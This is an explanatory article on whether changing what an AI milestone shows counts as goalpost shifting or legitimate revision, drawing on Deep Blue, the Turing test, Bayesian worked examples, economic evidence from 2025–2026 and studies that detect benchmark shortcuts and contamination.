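# Goalpost shifting and legitimate revision after AI milestones are passed

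## What a milestone is meant to show

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a named task that someone has said in advance would show that a machine completing it has some further property, called the target property. Beating the world chess champion was one milestone, and holding a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's was another. The target property is often general intelligence and sometimes danger, as when someone says that an AI able to do a certain task would be a threat. Machines have passed many milestones, and people regularly respond by changing their account of what the milestone showed.

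When people change their account of a milestone after a machine passes it, critics call this moving the goalposts. Defenders reply that the task turned out to have a narrower solution than anyone knew. The change is goalpost shifting, in the strict sense, if people make it to keep a conclusion they already held, and legitimate revision if they make it because of evidence about how the machine passed or what followed. The two are hard to tell apart, mainly because either can produce the same sentence in a newspaper. The best-known case, from chess, has some of both.

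### The chess case

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, explained that he started with chess because its rules and goal were sharply defined and because people generally thought skilful play required "thinking". He also hoped that a chess program would help solve harder problems, including translation and logical deduction. Others drew the same inference, which the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves* describes as the idea that a computer that could play chess might also solve other problems that seemed to need human intelligence.

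Shannon proposed a chess program that would look a few moves ahead, score each resulting position with a rough formula (nine for a queen, five for a rook, a little for mobility), and pick the move that leaves the best score after the opponent's best reply. This method was a narrow route, meaning a way of passing the milestone without the target property, and it was in print from the start. The decent argument that calculation alone would never be enough assumed that a program had to search to the end of the game. Shannon calculated how long that would take. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10<sup>3</sup> possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Strong human players plainly did something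 else, which looked like judgment.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess players. "They will be programs of general intelligence," he wrote, as temperamental as people, and one of them might well say that chess bored it and ask to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", to step back from a task and see it whole, and that a program with this ability would not limit itself to chess. He called the prediction speculation and warned that his opinions might change as AI developed.

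In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Kasparov and Hofstadter drew opposite lessons from that game. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice by the machine as his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". Hofstadter told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings.

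Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a match in May 1997, by a score of 3.5–2.5, as Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*. Hofstadter had revised his view some fifteen months before a machine did what his forecast was about. This counts slightly in his favor because he was not explaining away a result that had already happened, although he could surely see it coming.

The evidence about how Deep Blue played helps Hofstadter more. After the program's first match against Kasparov, the computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited Hofstadter's 1979 forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and judged it "thoroughly disproved" by a program built on the narrowest possible principles. Deep Blue could not learn or abstract. It could not answer "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Anyone could check these failures, whatever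 they hoped was true about machines, and we would expect them from a program that lacked general intelligence. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, since Kasparov had won the match by stepping outside the game to find the machine's weakness. He added that the point would stand even if the next program overcame that human advantage. But if Kasparov's win counted in favor of Hofstadter's idea, his loss a year later should count at least slightly against it.

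Hofstadter's next step is harder to defend. According to The Spokesman-Review, he had once put chess alongside musical composition and literature as a creative endeavor, but he now demoted it, arguing that it lacks the deep emotional qualities of music. He had just learned that he was unreliable at judging which tasks need a mind, yet he named two more with no visible loss of confidence. He was more forthcoming in a later interview, saying that he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion, and that progress was coming a little faster than he had thought.

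### Definition and evidence

Whether a revision like this is fair depends partly on how the milestone was originally connected to the target property. Someone can offer a milestone as a definition, so that passing it is what having the property means, or as evidence, so that passing it makes the property more likely but can still mislead.

Of all AI milestones, the Turing test is the one for which philosophers have most fully worked out what passing is meant to show. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to say which is which. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000) calls this a "simple operational definition of intelligence", which is the common reading. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) points out that if passing the test defines intelligence, the test is infallible by stipulation, and it becomes absurd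 to ask whether a machine that has passed is really intelligent.

The philosopher James Moor took the other view, treating the test as a source of inductive evidence about what goes on inside the machine. He set out this position in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) and defended it again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). A machine that passed a rigorous version would give us, he later wrote, "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". A later poor performance or an inspection of the machinery can overturn that inference. Block had imagined a device that converses well only by looking up replies in an enormous stored table. On Moor's reading, we can withdraw the inference after looking inside the device, whereas the definitional reading counts it as intelligent however it works.

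Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, agrees that Turing offered no definition (he told a radio audience in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking") but thinks Moor is wrong about what he offered instead. In 1948 Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether an observer calls something intelligent depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If so, she argues, there is no observer-independent fact for the test to be evidence of. She may well be right about Turing, but people who argue over whether a milestone showed general intelligence assume there is a fact to find, so Moor's account fits their dispute.

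Suppose someone defines intelligence as the ability to beat the chess champion. If a machine beats him and they say it isn't intelligent, they must now mean something different by the word, because the machine is intelligent by their original definition. If they had instead offered chess as evidence of intelligence, they could deny that the machine is intelligent without changing what they mean by the word. They would only be changing their estimate of how well chess tracks intelligence. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a common medicine triggers false positives on a blood test can trust the test less without redefining the disease. How much less weight a test should get is a question of probability, and the reduction can be large or very small.

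In Hofstadter's forecast, strong chess play was evidence of general intelligence. The forecast rested on an empirical claim that no program without general intelligence would ever play so well, and he gave a reason for it. Deep Blue was a counterexample, and he could drop the claim without changing what he meant by "intelligence".

Calling a milestone "only evidence" does not make a revision honest, since a person can discount any inconvenient test this way. People also rarely say in advance whether they are offering a milestone as a definition or as evidence. A critic can later hold them to a definition they never gave, and they can fall back on a weaker claim about evidence that nobody heard them make at the time.

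### Four ways to respond to a pass

Shannon wrote that a successful chess program would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking or "to further restrict our concept" of thinking. But people could respond in at least two other ways.

One response is to accept the conclusion that the milestone was meant to support. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1996 he told the New York Times, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." He conceded that he had expected a machine that searched selectively, as people do, and had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. He still called it thinking because the program also discarded useless lines of play, and he saw its difference from human thought as a matter of proportion.

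One can deny that the machine met the conditions. In the nineteenth century, showmen exhibited the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine. Most of those who wrote about it, including Edgar Allan Poe, correctly concluded that it hid a human player. Shannon points out that Poe's argument was bad, because it assumed a true machine would never lose. So a denial can be correct even when the reasoning for it is poor.

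One can give the milestone less weight, as Hofstadter did with chess. This means keeping the same target property but no longer treating success at the task as strong evidence of it.

One can also change the target property itself. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, describes the field's history partly in this way. As machines mastered one human skill after another, attention moved from humanlike intelligence to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability. Definitions differ, and the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is far from Turing's question. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it barely made the news, according to the article. Changing the target can be reasonable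 if the old one was badly chosen, but whoever changes it should first answer the old question.

Some people who look like goalpost shifters have kept the same standard throughout. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue in 1996, arguing that chess is mathematically trivial and that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had already argued against mechanical thought in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. His standard may be a poor one, but Deep Blue's success did not cause him to adopt it. A critic who accuses someone of goalpost shifting has to show that the same person set the earlier goalpost.

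### The AI effect

Many such reactions are examples of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this tendency in *Machines Who Think* and observed that it leaves the field with only the problems it hasn't yet solved. The usual slogan for the effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who reports in his *CV* that he said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet.

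The misquotation is about the label "AI", whereas Tesler's own version is about the target property, intelligence. The misquotation is fairly harmless, since working technologies do tend to lose the label and become ordinary software. Tesler also suggested that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. His list of books that cite the remark includes *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, so Hofstadter knew the pattern seventeen years before he became an example of it with Deep Blue.

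The pattern was easy to see in the 1990s. After the 1996 match, the forecaster Paul Saffo asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?", and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had wrongly predicted many more years of human supremacy in chess, and noticed "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent.

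Wounded pride is only one possible cause, though. Turing remarked in 1948 that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing when we can explain and predict its behavior. That would produce the AI effect even in people with no stake in human uniqueness. And if a task can be done by a narrow method, people who learn this should treat the task as weaker evidence of intelligence. The term "AI effect" describes a pattern, and it doesn't settle whether someone in a given case was protecting a belief or learning something.

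### Who is accusing whom

People in this dispute disagree about both how able AI is and how dangerous it is, and the usual labels conflate the two questions. On ability, a capability skeptic doubts that current AI is, or will soon become, generally intelligent, while an enthusiast thinks it already is or nearly is. The Scientific American article opens with an enthusiast, a friend of the writer's, who says that humanlike AI has already arrived and seems out of reach only because people keep moving the goalposts. On danger, the risk-concerned, whom critics call alarmists, think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, while a risk skeptic thinks a catastrophe unlikely. People in either group may hold any view of AI's abilities. Saffo was a risk skeptic in 1996, when he told people who feared machines that they need not "lose any sleep just yet".

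Any view on the first question can go with any view on the second. An enthusiast may expect very capable AI to be perfectly safe. Less obviously, a skeptic about AI's capabilities may also worry about its risks. In a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved on the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter*, the blogger imagines alien archaeologists studying an AI that did the sort of thing Alexander and Caesar did. They conclude that it was only matching patterns in its training data and never showed true intelligence. The blogger replies "So what?" and adds that for decades people have been surprised at how much AIs can do, such as play chess, without being "generally intelligent". Someone who takes that history seriously can fully agree with Hofstadter's 1996 revision and find it alarming, because if chess doesn't require general intelligence, some of the tasks that would make an AI dangerous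 may not require it either.

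## How passing a test can lower what the test shows

When a machine passes a milestone, people learn about both the machine and the task. The machine may have the general ability the task was meant to test, or the task may be solvable by a narrow method. Someone who was nearly sure the machine lacked that ability will mostly change their mind about the task, while someone who thought the machine might have it will mostly change their mind about the machine. We can use probability theory to work out how much each of them should change their mind.

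### A worked example

Let G be the claim that the system is general, R the claim that a narrow route to the milestone exists, and M the event that the system passes. P(G) is the probability someone gives to G, and P(G|M) is the probability they give it once they have learned M. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(G|M) = P(M|G) × P(G) / P(M)

The probability of G after a pass is the probability estimated before the test, multiplied by the probability of a pass if G were true, and divided by the overall probability of a pass.

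Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability skeptic and an enthusiast agree about the test and disagree only about the system. Both give a probability of 0.2 that a narrow route exists. They treat this as independent of whether the system is general (G), since it is a fact about the task. Both think a general system would pass with probability 0.9, because even a general system can have gaps. They also agree that a system that isn't general would pass with probability 0.5 if there is a narrow route (its developers might not find it) and 0.01 if there is none. The skeptic starts with P(G) = 0.01 and the enthusiast with 0.5.

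For a system that isn't general, the overall chance of passing is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108. A general system is about 8.3 times as likely to pass (0.9/0.108). This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass supports G, and it is the same for both people.

Out of 10,000 imagined cases, the skeptic expects 100 general systems, of which 90 pass. Of the 9,900 others, 990 pass by a narrow route and about 79 pass by luck. General systems therefore account for only 90 of about 1,159 passes, so P(G|M) is about 0.08. Narrow routes exist in 1,008 of those passes (the 990, plus 18 where the system was general), so P(R|M) is about 0.87.

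The enthusiast expects 5,000 general systems, of which 4,500 pass, plus 500 narrow passes and 40 lucky ones. After a pass, the enthusiast's probability is about 0.89 for G and about 0.28 for R.

Both have reasoned correctly from the same result. The skeptic says that the test could be passed with a trick, and the enthusiast says that the system is probably general. To the enthusiast, the skeptic seems to be making excuses, but the skeptic's probability for G has risen nearly eightfold and is still small because it started very small.

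If someone then confirms that a narrow route exists, the skeptic's count becomes 1,008 passes, 18 of them by general systems, and the skeptic's P(G) falls to about 0.018. The enthusiast's falls to about 0.64. Statisticians call this "explaining away". R and G were unrelated before the test, but once the system has passed, evidence for one counts against the other because either one could explain the pass. Both people's estimates of P(G) are still higher than before the test, because even with a known narrow route, a general system is more likely to pass than a narrow one (0.9 against 0.5).

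| What they learn | Skeptic's probability that the system is general | Enthusiast's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| The system passes | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| It passes, and a narrow route exists | 0.018 | 0.64 |
| It passes, and no narrow route exists | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| It fails | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The test is also weaker evidence after the first pass. Suppose a second, unrelated system passes it, and the skeptic had started at 0.01 for that system too. Because the skeptic now assigns a probability of 0.87 to a narrow route existing, the likelihood ratio has dropped from 8.3 to about 2.1. The second pass raises the skeptic's probability only to 0.02, where the same pass a year earlier would have raised it to 0.08. Bayes' rule requires this smaller update, although from outside it looks exactly like goalpost shifting.

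A pass shows nothing about general intelligence if a narrow system is just as likely to pass as a generally intelligent one. If the narrow system is more likely to pass, a pass is evidence against general intelligence. Most people are generally intelligent but can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in a second, so anything that can is probably a calculator. Beating the world chess champion now seems to be a similar milestone, since a cheap program can do it and almost no general intelligence we know of can.

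### What a failure would have shown

Bayes' rule also limits what people can say about failures. A system either passes or fails, so the probability that it is general is the probability that it is general and passes, plus the probability that it is general and fails. Each of those is the probability of the result times the probability of generality given that result:

P(G) = P(M) × P(G|M) + P(not M) × P(G|not M)

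A person's confidence before a test that a system is general is the average of the confidence they would have after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each result is. So if they think both results are possible and would count a failure as evidence against generality, they must count a pass as evidence for it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee noticed that the accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also took a good life as proof, because they said witches pretend to be virtuous. People heard only one of these arguments in any one case, so it could sound reasonable. The mathematics is standard and is also called the "law of total expectation" (LessWrong, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*).

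The rule fixes the size of the changes as well as their direction. Rearranged, it reads:

P(M) × [P(G|M) − P(G)] = P(not M) × [P(G) − P(G|not M)]

The skeptic in the example expects a failure with probability 0.88. A failure would lower P(G) by only about 0.009, while a pass would raise it by about 0.068. The more confidently someone predicts failure, the more a pass should change their estimate compared with a failure. Around 2023, critics could point out that language models didn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Anyone who counted that against the models' generality has to count the later success in their favor, though perhaps by very little. The same applies to enthusiasts. The enthusiast in the example should lower P(G) from 0.5 to 0.10 after a failure, and can't blame every failure on a badly worded prompt.

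A skeptic can legitimately discount a pass after the fact by learning something new about how it happened. But the same rule applies to the investigation. After the pass, the skeptic expects with probability 0.87 that a narrow route exists, and finding one would lower P(G) from 0.08 to 0.018. If a decisive search rules one out, P(G) has to rise to 0.48. A skeptic who looks for a narrow route is therefore taking a real risk, provided they report the result either way. Experiments that detect narrow routes are rarely that decisive, so in practice P(G) would move less in both directions.

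### Many milestones at once

A skeptic can fairly reasonably explain away one pass. This gets harder if the same system keeps passing, because the skeptic has to start each test with the probability they held after the last one. Suppose one system passes three tests like the one above, each with its own 0.2 chance of having a narrow route, and suppose the results are independent of one another once we know whether the system is general. The likelihood ratios multiply, giving 8.3 × 8.3 × 8.3, or about 579. The skeptic's probability that the system is general rises from 0.01 to 0.08, then to 0.41, then to 0.85. Going back to 0.01 before every test is a mistake, even if each separate excuse is plausible.

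I think this is the best argument enthusiasts have, and it depends heavily on the word "independent".

Suppose one discovery opens a narrow route to all three tests, so that either every test has such a route or none does. Three passes then raise the skeptic's probability only to about 0.23. If any system that passes one test also passes the other two, three passes provide the same evidence as one, and the skeptic's probability stays at 0.08.

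*The AI Progress Paradox* (Newman, 2023) makes this point with a comparison to tennis. Winning all four major tournaments is remarkable, but nobody concludes that the winner could also play professional basketball. Newman thought the tasks language models were then mastering, such as the bar exam and summarizing documents, also resembled one another. None needed background that a new employee would lack in the first five minutes on the job, and a qualified person could do each in short, separate steps without going back to revise.

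Developers can also create the overlap themselves. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on experts. Companies pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and example answers that target the abilities the benchmarks measure. Even without such spending, teams end up at least indirectly tuning their models to any test set published in advance, according to *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. It proposes letting a judge design the tasks and keep them secret until the test.

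Training for a test weakens the argument from many milestones in two ways. It makes the results less independent, since one company with one budget is behind them all. It also makes a narrow route more likely on each individual test. If P(R) is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the likelihood ratio for one pass falls to about 2.2, and even three fully independent passes raise the skeptic's probability only to 0.10.

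But if developers can build a narrow method for any task they are willing to fund, the lack of general intelligence may not hold them back much on valuable or dangerous tasks. The skeptic's reply also doesn't cover tasks that nobody trained the system for, so a skeptic who relies on it should be willing to say which of those tasks the system will fail.

### Newman's argument from hindsight

Newman also offers a general defence of moving the goalposts. He argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them, so progress makes the remaining distance look longer. His main example is the self-driving car. Builders can't take a car out on the road and learn about windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't cover enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can deal with trash. Nobody he knew of had foreseen that people would disable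 the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

Newman thinks general intelligence is the same kind of problem, and he cites chess as an early example. A more recent one is the Advanced Placement biology exam. Almost anyone would have said that a top score required substantial reasoning. When OpenAI's GPT-4 got one, Newman concluded that shallow reasoning plus an enormous store of knowledge was enough, and wrote that "only by reaching the goal can we understand that the goal was incomplete."

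Newman is describing the skeptic in the example, who raises the probability that a narrow route exists from 0.2 to 0.87. That update is sound, and he is right that a pass can teach people something about a task that they couldn't easily have learned otherwise. But "only" is too strong, because Shannon had published the narrow route for chess in 1950, and anyone who took it seriously could have given R a high probability decades before Deep Blue.

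The biology exam raises a more serious problem. With chess, people could read the program and see that it searched through moves. Newman inferred that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow, largely from its passing the exam and his belief that it was far from general. That inference is reasonable, but the skeptic's 0.08 already includes it. A skeptic who then treats the narrow route as an established fact and drops to 0.018 has counted the same evidence twice. This mistake is easy to make because, a few months later, "it must have used a trick" and "we found the trick" sound similar.

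Someone could also turn Newman's argument into a rule that every pass will reveal a narrow route. Under the two-way constraint, a person who expects this should set P(R) to 1 before the next test, and each pass will then have a likelihood ratio of 1.8. That ratio is small, but ten independent passes would raise the skeptic's probability from 0.01 to 0.78. Newman didn't go this far. He warned against reading too much into milestones, and also against assuming that AI would take a long time to reach any particular one.

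In 2023 he could say that self-driving cars still weren't ready. Waymo has since run commercial taxis without drivers in several American cities, so a problem that keeps growing as people work on it can still get solved. He also described what language models can do as a string of unrelated tasks that would each take a person a few minutes. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), a later essay by Patel, reports a result that clearly doesn't fit this description: an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. A skeptic can say that the tasks AI does well have easily checked answers in common, and this fits the recent successes better. But the skeptic drew this new boundary after AI crossed the old one, so it should get credit only for what it predicts from now on.

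### Patel's argument from missing economic effects

In a section of his December 2025 essay titled "Goal post shifting is justified", Patel considers what happened after AI passed its milestones. He concedes that skeptics are often fairly accused of shifting the goalposts. But he says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had since solved what he and others had thought were the remaining obstacles to AGI: general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. Yet AI could not fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is roughly what he means by AGI, and companies weren't earning trillions of dollars from their models. He concluded that "my previous definition of AGI was too narrow".

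Revenue can refute the empirical belief that a system with those three abilities could do most office jobs, though it can't refute a definition. If we read Patel this way, his revision has the same form as Hofstadter's about chess. He keeps the target property, doing nearly all knowledge work, and gives the milestones less weight. His evidence is better than a feeling that the machine isn't really thinking, because sales figures are public and he doesn't control them.

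He also predicted his own next revision. He expected that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, and that models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected to say then that AGI still needed something else, which he couldn't yet name. If he expects to decide in 2030 that continual learning wasn't enough, he should already doubt that it is. He apparently does, which is consistent, but it means he can't use continual learning as his criterion for AGI and can only use the share of jobs automated.

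How much we can infer from the missing revenue depends on how much a general system would have earned by then. Patel's estimate was trillions of dollars a year, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages, but this is probably too simple. Elsewhere in the essay he expects competition between the leading companies to stay fierce, which would push prices down toward costs. Companies selling general AI cheaply might collect only a small part of the wages it replaced. He also says that the best workers produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. A system could therefore match the median worker at everything and still earn surprisingly little because it was mediocre, not because it was narrow.

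### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

Many people instead explain the missing effects by saying that firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, so even a fully capable AI could have little effect at first. Patel calls this "cope". He borrows a reply from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy right away, and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that an AI would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm could copy a good AI worker without the usual risk of a bad hire.

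The two sides disagree about how quickly general AI would have large economic effects, and Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that such effects would certainly be absent without general AI, and that after a pass the enthusiast puts the probability that the system is general at 0.89. If adoption is so slow that the effects would probably be absent anyway (say with probability 0.9), seeing none lowers the enthusiast's probability only to 0.88. If a general system would spread as fast as Patel thinks, so that the chance of seeing no effects is only 0.1, it should fall to about 0.45. The absence also counts for more as time passes. Google had released Gemini 3 only the month before Patel wrote, so its lack of economic effects showed almost nothing. The lack of effects from earlier models counted for more, because they had been on sale for years.

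The immigrant comparison is good but incomplete. An immigrant joins an economy whose contracts, liability rules and management practices are set up for human workers. However capable an AI is, a hospital that wants to use it has to settle who is responsible for its errors and which records it may see. This would slow adoption in medicine or law, but it does much less to explain why people weren't using AI to start new firms, which had no old habits to change.

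Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects arrive gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2026, he said that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allowed for a possible break in the pattern if AI begins to improve itself. If he is right, the lack of economic effects is rather weak evidence about AI's ability, and neither side should rely on it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier version of Patel's argument, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected capability, adoption or both to grow exponentially, which would make small effects today compatible with very large ones soon after.

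One way to separate the two explanations is to look at experiments in which people have already given an AI the job, so reluctance to adopt AI isn't the obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, describes a real cafe and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode still lists complex real-world tasks among the things that models struggle with. That favors Patel's explanation, at least for the models of mid-2026, although a few odd experiments are weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy.

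AI companies are another such place, since their staff have strong reasons to use their own models and know how to. According to Patel's November essay, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Slow adoption doesn't easily explain the low February figure, so the model probably wasn't yet able to lead more of the work. The rise over the next six months suggests that willing employers adopt a model quickly once it can do the work. Both points support what Patel said in 2025, but they also mean that his description of the models had become out of date in at least one kind of skilled work.

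### What the 2026 revenue figures change

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for AGI. Taken literally against tens of trillions of dollars in wages, that implies revenue of a few billion dollars, which was probably too low even then and is certainly wrong now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its figure from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds the money actually received when sales are growing. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which comes to about $67 billion a year.

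OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The two companies calculate these figures differently, but adding them gives roughly $130 billion. If knowledge workers earn, say, $30 trillion, that is now about 230 times the companies' combined revenue, or a little over two orders of magnitude more. Patel's premise that AI companies aren't earning trillions is still true, but these two are already well on the way to the hundreds of billions he expected by 2030. By the two-way constraint, if low revenue was evidence that the models lacked important abilities, revenue that grows faster than he expected is evidence that they lack fewer of them.

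Revenue has also turned out to be a noisy measure of ability over short periods. OpenAI's revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below what the company had hoped for, in the same autumn that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Customers may not need that kind of ability, as Patel would predict. They may also not have found uses for it yet, or may have been spending the money with Anthropic, whose revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Two months of sales are too little data to distinguish between these explanations.

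Patel has changed his forecast a great deal and says so openly. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. In November 2026 he wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, through AI that automates AI research. As evidence, he cites the mathematics results and the data on AI companies' own research first, not revenue.

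However, he has not changed his verdict on current systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days after that essay, he calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." This fits the standard he set in 2025, since a system that can't replace a video editor can't do 95% of knowledge work. But he no longer assumes that AI must meet that standard before it can speed up its own development.

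## Finding out whether a system took a narrow route

Nobody can read a language model the way people could read Deep Blue's program, because the model's method is spread over billions of numbers set during training. So people who say that a model "only pattern-matched" its way past a milestone are usually guessing. They can make the guess testable by naming the pattern, because then someone can remove it from the test and see whether the score falls.

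### BERT and the word "not"

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, had taken a narrow route. Each question gave a claim, a reason for it, and two background assumptions, or warrants. The model had to pick the warrant that made the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

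BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of about 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this score, since the questions need knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. They found that some words appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. The strongest cue was "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no argument to understand, it still scored 71%.

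This showed that word cues were enough to get most of the score, but BERT might still have followed the argument when it had the whole question. To find out, Niven and Kao added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, so that the other warrant became correct. Any word that pointed to the right answer in the original pointed to the wrong one in the copy, while someone who followed the argument could answer both. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

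"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is about right for the BERT trained in the study. It is weaker evidence about what such a model could learn, because this one was trained on 1,210 questions full of cues, and picking up the cues was an easy way to improve.

### What each check can show

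Researchers now have several checks of this kind. Each can suggest that a system took a narrow route, but the result may have another cause.

| Check | Result that suggests a narrow route | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove information the task should need | The score stays well above chance | The system worked out what was missing |
| Reword or rearrange items, keeping the same right answer | The score falls | The new wording is less clear |
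| Change items so that a different answer is right | The system keeps giving the old answer | The change is hard to notice |
| Use items written after training | The score is lower than on old items | The new items are harder |
| Search the training data for test items | The items are there, and the system does better on them than on others | Widely copied items are also easier |
| Try a related task that needs the same ability | The system fails | The related task needs something else as well |

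The opposite results count in favor of the target property, but only against the narrow routes that someone thought to test.

Fresh items are most informative when people have taken both the old and new versions of a test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Human contestants did better in 2025, so the newer problems were probably no harder, yet the models did worse on them. The researchers cautiously suggested that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data.

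A direct search of the training data would be better evidence, but AI companies rarely give access to it, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that merely mentioning a test's name raised models' scores on it, which is hard to explain unless the models had encountered the test before.

A system can exploit the way a test's questions are written even if it has never seen the test. Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only language model, released a year before the test existed, and trained it on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

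Transfer to related tasks is harder to interpret. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" One group of researchers found that language models did at least as well as the average person. Another group shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool. If the first group is right, the models' performance should recover when they are given a tool that counts.

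### Medical questions without the pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent match to Niven and Kao's study. It tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. Clinicians helped pick 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% of these right with the image and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

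The researchers then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score dropped to 20%, so the familiar wrong options had apparently been helping it. With the image, the same change raised its score to 91%, as we would expect if the system uses the picture and the new options are easier to rule out.

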